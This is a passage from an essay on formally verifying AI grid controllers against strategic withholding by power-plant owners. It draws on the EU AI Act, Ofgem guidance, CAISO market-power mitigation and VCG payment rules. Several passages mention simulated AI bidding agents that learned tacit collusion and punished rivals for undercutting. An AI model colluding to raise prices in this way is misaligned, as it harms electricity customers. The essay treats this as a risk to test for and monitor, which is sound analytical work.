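The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for uses of AI in the electricity supply that it classes as high-risk, but this category is about physical safety. It covers AI systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Act's introductory text describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety.

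A program that bids for a power plant doesn't fit that description. Under the Act, a component also counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. But a bidding program that raises profits by withholding power hasn't malfunctioned, even if a shortage follows, because it is doing what its owner bought it to do.

The controller that dispatches the grid is a more natural candidate for a safety component, but its status is also unclear. Under the Act's introductory text, safety components are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, whereas a grid needs something to dispatch it. If the Act covers the controller, the requirements would apply to the operator's software but not to the companies' bidding software.

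Britain's regulator, Ofgem, addresses market conduct more directly in the pricing and trading section of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), published in May. Ofgem warns that companies could break competition law if they use AI to fix bids or exchange sensitive information with competitors, and that some uses might amount to abuse of a dominant position. It recommends oversight, monitoring and an audit trail confirming that a company has tested its system for possible breaches.

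These warnings don't clearly cover tacit collusion. The simulated generators didn't agree on bids or exchange information while trading, and each could be too small to dominate the market. Ofgem also acknowledges that AI systems can't be fully tested or explained, so a clean audit trail would be useful evidence that the software competes, but not proof.

Ofgem's guidance on AI sets out good practice and adds no new obligations. Ofgem considers the existing rules, including REMIT, appropriate for governing AI, but says its approach may change.

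In June, Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) asked companies and others how they check that their AI systems work as intended. The questions explicitly cover trading, pricing and market functioning, as well as grid reliability. It also asked how risks could spread between connected systems, which is the right question to ask about a dispatch controller facing bidders that learn. But it proposed no new legal or regulatory requirements, and it closed on August 12. A later consultation, Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, proposes guidance on good practice.

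Voluntary guidance could still help enforcement. Ofgem could recommend that companies force a bidding agent to undercut its rivals in a simulation and record how the other agents respond. Companies that followed this advice would learn about collusion before their customers paid for it. A company that saw the other agents punish the undercutting, and used its agent anyway, would find it much harder to claim that it hadn't known.

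## How could strategic behaviour be written into a guarantee?

An engineer who doubts that regulators will act in time can make the guarantee cover some of the owners' conduct without predicting what any trading desk will do. The proof can allow for a fixed amount of withheld capacity, or a contract can make a named company responsible for supplying the power. The controller can also check for missing capacity as it runs, correct offers that reflect market power, or follow payment rules that make withholding unprofitable. Grid operators already use versions of several of these designs, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

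### Allowing for a fixed amount of withholding

The nondeterministic models that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behaviour suit this purpose, as long as the engineers limit how much the owners can withhold at once. Let W be the set of withdrawals that they decide to allow for. The guarantee is then:

for every withdrawal w in W, P(demand is not met, given w) ≤ ε

W might contain every case in which a single company withholds some or all of its plants while the others offer theirs.

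The verifier needs to check only each company's largest possible withdrawal, because extra capacity never makes a shortage worse as long as the controller can decline a plant it doesn't need. Timing is harder to handle, because an owner who offers a plant in the morning and withdraws it at 5 p.m. does more harm than one who never offered it, since the operator has made no other arrangements. The engineers therefore have to state how late a withdrawal can come. For complicated cases, ARIA proposes using AI to search for the most damaging choices the model allows, though a search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than a proof.

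The expensive part is the spare capacity. In the earlier example, the grid has ten 500-megawatt units and a demand of 4,000 megawatts, and one owner has four of the units. The other six can supply only 3,000 megawatts, so the owner is pivotal, and no software can guarantee supply if W allows the owner to withhold all four. Adding two units owned by others would raise the supply without the owner to exactly 4,000 megawatts. That is enough only if all eight of those units work, and at the earlier breakdown rate at least one would be broken about a third of the time. Restoring the original tolerance of two breakdowns would take four added units in total.

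| Units the owner may withhold | Units needed to tolerate two breakdowns as well | Extra capacity | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None | None |
| One | 11 | 500 MW | $50 million |
| Two | 12 | 1,000 MW | $100 million |
| Four | 14 | 2,000 MW | $200 million |

The cost figures are illustrative and based on $100,000 a year for each megawatt of capacity. If demand stayed at 4,000 megawatts all year, full protection would add about $5.70 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. Some customers might think that a fair price for not depending on one company. But if the owner offers all four of its units, the larger grid falls short only when seven of the fourteen units break at once, which happens in about two hours out of a million. Customers would be paying for 2,000 megawatts almost entirely as insurance against a single owner.

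Changing who owns the plants may be cheaper than building more. If the owner sold two of its units, and no company then had more than two, twelve units would give the same protection as fourteen. The four new units would not add this protection if the same owner bought them.

California has recently come close to this kind of protection without aiming for it. The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), from the Department of Market Monitoring at CAISO, the state's grid operator, uses the residual supply index, which is the supply that remains without the largest suppliers, divided by demand. An index below 1 means that demand can't be met without those suppliers. In the ten-unit grid, the index would be 3,000 / 4,000, or 0.75. In California's day-ahead market, the index without the single largest supplier was below 1 in 24 hours of 2024 and in no hours of 2025. Without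 the three largest, it was below 1 in 176 hours of 2024 and 23 hours of 2025. The monitors attribute the improvement to new batteries and lower demand.

An engineer couldn't copy that result directly into a certificate. The calculation doesn't treat the big private utilities as suppliers that might withhold power, and it counts all the imports that other sellers offer, up to the limits of the lines. It also covers the whole market, so it can't show whether one town depends on one plant. Supply was tighter closer to delivery. In 535 fifteen-minute intervals, the real-time market, which covers much of the western United States, couldn't have met demand without power that the three largest suppliers could have withheld, up from 363 intervals the year before.

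The guarantee also requires up-to-date information about who controls each plant. A merger, or a contract that gives one company control of another's output, can invalidate the guarantee overnight. California's operator already collects much of this information, because it has to group plants by owner when it tests for market power. But even with perfect records, the guarantee wouldn't cover two large owners withholding at the same time if W allowed for only one.

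### Making someone answer for the power

A contract can secure the same capacity without a spare plant to back up every large owner. In the town that can safely import 600 of its 1,000 megawatts, the operator could buy the right to the local plant's 400 megawatts for a year. The proof that the town keeps its supply would still assume that the plant delivers, but a named company would now have promised to deliver.

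The contract can penalise withholding without an investigation. Suppose the owner sells the 400 megawatts at $60 per megawatt-hour and has to pay the market price for anything it fails to deliver. If the plant is off when the price is $1,000, the owner loses 400 × $940, or $376,000 an hour, whether a pipe burst or a trader kept the plant idle. That gives the owner a strong reason to maintain the pipes. But it doesn't keep the town supplied, because there is no replacement power to buy when the lines into the town are full.

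The contract may also be expensive, because the owner can charge more knowing that the town has no other source. The operator is in a better position if it starts negotiating years ahead, when it can credibly threaten to build a battery or a third line instead.

A developer who relies on contracts should record who is responsible for each part of the assumption:

- The companies that serve customers must buy enough capacity.
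- The plant owner must keep the plant working and offer it.
- The operator must check each day that the offers match the contracts.
- The regulator must penalise whoever fails.

California's "resource adequacy" programme divides the work in roughly this way, and its record shows why an engineer shouldn't assume that all contracted megawatts will be available. The programme counts some customers' promises to use less power as capacity. In the summer of 2025, about 26 percent of one large category of these promises needed more than four hours' notice. Those not selected in the day-ahead market had no duty to be available when the operator lined up extra capacity afterwards. Batteries are a larger problem. According to CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring, batteries under contract have often lacked enough charge in critical periods to deliver for three or four hours straight, and the programme's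 availability payments and penalties don't give owners a very strong incentive to keep them available.

RTO Insider's *CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (DMM)*, a page of industry news, reports that FERC fined the power producer AES $6 million for failing to meet such obligations at eight of its 12 generating units in Southern California. A fine of that size may encourage better behaviour, but the engineer still has to decide how many megawatts to count on for this evening. A sensible figure would be based on how much each kind of contract delivered on past evenings when power was short.

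The duty to offer power may also apply to only part of a market. In May 2026 California's day-ahead market opened to other western grids, whose plant owners are not under the same duty. An expert committee that advises the operator had worried that these owners might hold back some gas-fired capacity to avoid having to buy fuel at short notice. That reason would be innocent, but a proof that assumed the Californian duty applied everywhere would include power that these owners had no duty to offer.

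### Monitoring the assumption and switching to a backup

The controller can keep checking whatever the proof assumes about availability. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example, a self-driving car has to meet its full specification in the conditions its designers modelled, and a smaller core specification everywhere else. Runtime monitors check whether the modelled conditions still hold. If they don't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over. ARIA planned something similar for its own systems, with a backup that performs less well but has stronger guarantees in more situations.

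On a grid, the monitor would compare the capacity on offer for each remaining hour of the day with the amount that the proof assumed. It would need to detect a gap early. Suppose only seven of the ten units will be available from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m., which leaves the grid 500 megawatts short. The grid has a 500-megawatt battery that can run for four hours when full but is now half full. If the monitor detects the gap at noon, the controller can fill the battery with spare midday power and no customers lose power. If it detects the gap at 5 p.m., the battery runs out at 7 p.m. and customers using 500 megawatts in total lose power for two hours.

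When the batteries are empty and every available plant and import is in use, the backup can only ration the power that is left. A grid can't stop and wait, as a self-driving car can by pulling over. The backup can spare hospitals, rotate outages between districts and keep the frequency in range, so that a shortage of 500 megawatts doesn't make the whole grid collapse.

An invented calculation shows how much the value of a monitor depends on the promise. Take the earlier guarantee of one in a million per hour, with an assumption that fails in one hour out of a thousand. Suppose that the monitor detects 99 percent of these failures in time, and that the backup then keeps the grid within its operating limits 99.9 percent of the time. The risk of breaking an operating limit is at most:

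0.000001 + (0.001 × 0.01) + (0.001 × 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000012

With the monitor, the risk is about 12 in a million, compared with roughly 1,000 in a million without it. But if the promise is to keep every customer supplied, and the backup can obtain enough power in only 30 percent of the hours when the assumption fails, the risk is about 700 in a million, which is not much better than having no monitor. The rates would also have to hold on the evenings when supply is tightest.

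Human operators already run a crude version of such a backup. Before the morning and evening peaks, California's operators enter demand forecasts well above what they expect, so that the software keeps more plants ready. They also start some plants by hand. The market has an automatic product for the same purpose, but the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring considers its 15-minute horizon too short and recommends a horizon of one to four hours.

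A monitor that relies on owners' declarations will miss a false one until the plant fails to start. The operator can order occasional test starts, though these use fuel. An owner might also trigger the backup on purpose. If the backup buys emergency power at high prices, a company with several plants can withdraw one and sell the backup the output of the rest. California's monitors have a similar worry about scarcity pricing, which raises prices when reserves run low. They warn that rules that don't count all the available capacity could encourage owners to withhold supply to trigger the higher prices.

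*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sketches a more ambitious monitor, which would continually estimate how far the world model had drifted from reality and would restrict the system or collect more data when the safety margin became too small. The paper is a research agenda, and its running example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot travels the same corridors hundreds of times a day, whereas a grid may have only a few evenings a year on which an owner has a strong reason to withhold, so a monitor would have little data from such evenings before it was needed.

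### Market software that corrects offers

Economic withholding is easier to deal with, because the plant is on offer and only its price is wrong. American grid operators have software that checks for this before the market clears. In California it works in five steps, the order of which comes from CAISO's *Day-Ahead Market* (2026) and the test itself from CAISO's *Market Power Mitigation Procedures* (2026):

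1. The software runs a trial market with the submitted offers and finds which lines are full.
2. For each full line, it identifies the three sellers that control the most power able to relieve the line. If everyone else's plants couldn't do the job without them, it classes the line as uncompetitive.
3. It calculates how much of the price at each plant comes from congestion on uncompetitive lines.
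4. If that congestion would raise a plant's price, the software caps the plant's offer at the system energy price or at a default offer based on the plant's costs, whichever is higher. An offer already below the cap stays as it is.
5. It runs the real market with the revised offers.

Suppose the town's local plant costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run and offers its 400 megawatts at $900, while power outside the town costs $50. The lines into the town are full and nobody else can supply those 400 megawatts, so the plant fails the test. Default offers usually add 10 percent to the running cost, which makes this one $44. The software cuts the plant's offer to the higher of the default offer and the outside price, which is $50, and the owner's revenue falls by $340,000 an hour. The software makes this correction before the power flows, without anyone having accused the owner of wrongdoing.

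In *System Market Power Discussion*, Harvey (2019) explained that the test deliberately errs towards finding too much market power, because there is no time for a more sophisticated one while the market is clearing. Scott Harvey had disputed the evidence of withholding in California's crisis, and later sat on the committee that advises the state's grid operator on its markets. A plant that fails the test may face real competition, and the software may then wrongly cut an offer that was high for a good reason.

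In the real-time market, the software also calculates how much power the three largest sellers could physically withhold, by counting their plants at the lowest output they could reach in the next interval. This is very close to the worst case that a proof about bounded withholding would need, and California's operator computes it every few minutes. The operator uses the result to correct offers, but not to decide how much backup power to buy.

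If the test fails to run, the operator uses a default list drawn from the previous 60 trading days. Most lines count as competitive only if they were full in at least ten hours and passed the test at least three-quarters of the time. If there is too little data, they count as uncompetitive. Path 15, the route that was too full to carry much power north in January 2001, instead counts as competitive unless recent data show otherwise.

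CAISO Department of Market Monitoring gives these hourly averages for 2025:

| | Day-ahead market | 15-minute market |
|---|---|---|
| Offers subject to correction | 3,855 MW | 5,217 MW |
| Offers the software lowered | 1,074 MW (28%) | 990 MW (19%) |
| Estimated extra output as a result | 27 MW | 75 MW |

The last row could mean that few owners wanted to withhold power, or that they didn't try because they knew the software would correct their offers. The monitors can't tell which, because they can't rerun the market without the corrections. They did simulate a day-ahead market in which every supplier offered power at or near cost, and found that actual prices were about 12 percent higher. Most of that gap came from the costs of starting plants and keeping them running. The monitors judged the market competitive overall.

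PJM also uses a three-pivotal-supplier test. The entire region failed it in the auction for capacity in 2026 and 2027, so PJM applied its offer limits to all existing power plants, according to PJM's *2026/2027 BRA Report*. MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* quotes the head of PJM's independent monitor, which concluded that the energy market's results were competitive in 2025 but that the auctions for capacity in later years were not. The energy technology company GridBeyond reports that the monitor has also recommended that PJM use cost-based offers for *all* plants that fail the test. This suggests that some of those plants can still run on higher offers.

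A verifier could prove, for example, that software like this corrects every offer that fails the test and never cuts one below the plant's default. The proof would need good data on fuel prices and running costs, because a default offer that is too high leaves room for abuse and one that is too low makes the owner run at a loss. It would show that the software applies the rule correctly, but not that the rule prevents withholding.

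### What the offer checks miss

The software can lower an owner's offer, but it can't correct for power that the owner doesn't offer. In the invented hour with four plants, the company that withheld part of plant B offered the rest of its power at cost, so the software would have had no offer to correct.

California's rules against physical withholding include falsely reported breakdowns, refusals to offer a plant that would be profitable without market power, and output below what the operator ordered. But for a false breakdown, the rules mainly provide for a report to FERC, which brings back the delays of ordinary enforcement. Selling power at a higher price in another market doesn't count as withholding under the rules, so the exports that left California short in August 2020 would not count merely because the sellers were paid more elsewhere.

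California's software doesn't correct offers from hybrid plants, which typically combine a battery with solar panels, because the operator hasn't worked out a default offer for them. The software tests for market power behind full lines inside California but assumes that the state's grid as a whole is competitive. The market monitors disagree, and they found that a single supplier was pivotal in 24 hours of 2024.

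Correcting an offer can also leave the grid with less power later. Suppose the owner of a four-hour battery asks a high price at 3 p.m. because the grid will need the battery at 7 p.m. If the software cuts the offer, the market may buy the energy at 3 p.m. and leave the battery empty for the evening. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring finds that corrections have had very little effect on batteries so far, but it wants default offers that are higher in the afternoon and lower in the evening. Anyone who puts such a check into a safety-critical controller should verify its effect on evening reserves as well as on prices.

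### Proving that withholding doesn't pay

The remaining design requires that no company earn more by withholding capacity than by offering all of it, which removes the reason to withhold. This condition compares two runs of the same market, so nobody can check it by watching one run. Computer scientists call such conditions hyperproperties, and Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow them in safety specifications. California's market rules already use a related comparison, treating conduct as uncompetitive if it wouldn't be in the company's interest without market power.

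The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is a payment rule that satisfies the condition. It pays each company the costs that its plants save everyone else. In the four-plant example, suppose a blackout costs customers $1,000 for each megawatt-hour they lose. Without A and B, plants C and D would run at full output for $52,000, and a shortage of 500 megawatts would cost customers another $500,000. If the company offers the full output of A and B, the only cost to others is $6,000 for running C at half output. The company therefore receives $552,000 − $6,000 = $546,000, and its profit after running costs is $524,000.

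If the company holds back 150 megawatts of B, the others' costs rise to $22,000 and the company's payment falls to $530,000. Its running costs fall too, but its profit is $514,000, which is $10,000 less than if it had withheld nothing, as the rule is designed to ensure.

This honesty requires an excessive payment, more than four times the $130,000 the company would have received by withholding in the ordinary auction. The payment is so large because the company is pivotal, meaning there would be a blackout without it, and the rule pays it for preventing that blackout. Customers might reasonably prefer the ordinary auction, even with the withholding.

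A controller could satisfy the condition more cheaply by paying a plant its running costs plus a fee for being available. If the town's plant received $40 per megawatt-hour for its costs and $10 an hour for each available megawatt, holding back 100 megawatts would lose the owner $1,000 an hour. The proof takes one line, but it holds only if the controller has accurate figures for the plant's costs and can verify that the capacity is real. An owner who persuaded the operator that the plant cost $45 per megawatt-hour to run would gain $2,000 an hour at full output.

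Any such proof also needs assumptions about what the owners want and know:

- **Profit in this market is the owner's only aim.** A company may own a financial contract that pays out when a line is full, and so profit from a shortage that costs its power plant money. California's operator monitors holders of these contracts for this reason.
- **Owners act separately.** The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule makes full offers best for each company alone, but companies that coordinate may still gain by holding back.
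- **Today's offer doesn't affect tomorrow's profits.** An owner might accept a loss this week to teach rivals to keep their prices high, much as the learning agents in the seven-point network punished undercutting.
- **The model covers what owners know about one another.** Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, a full offer is best whatever an owner expects its rivals to do. In an ordinary auction the best offer depends on those expectations, so the proof has to cover them too.

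The two 2026 grid controllers discussed earlier, GradMAP and the one by Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, don't address these questions, because in both, safety means staying within physical limits.

Even where a full proof isn't feasible, a verifier could search for counterexamples, cases where an owner earns more by making less power available. California's payments to battery owners would be a good place to start. An owner may sell power a day ahead and then find that the battery lacks the charge to deliver it. The owner has to buy the power back, often at a loss, but can be reimbursed under a rule designed for ordinary power plants. Battery owners received more than $9 million through this rule in 2025. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring says the rule essentially removes owners' financial reason to have batteries full for the evening peak, when the grid needs them most.

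The rule was also open to manipulation, because the payments depended partly on the battery's own bids and on settings its owner chose. According to RTO Insider, FERC approved fines against Sonoran West Solar Holdings for misleading figures about how much charge its batteries held, which had led to undue payments. In November 2024, California's grid operator proposed to cap the bids used in the calculation. The monitors think the cap largely stops owners from inflating the payments, but a battery that is empty when the evening peak begins can still be reimbursed.
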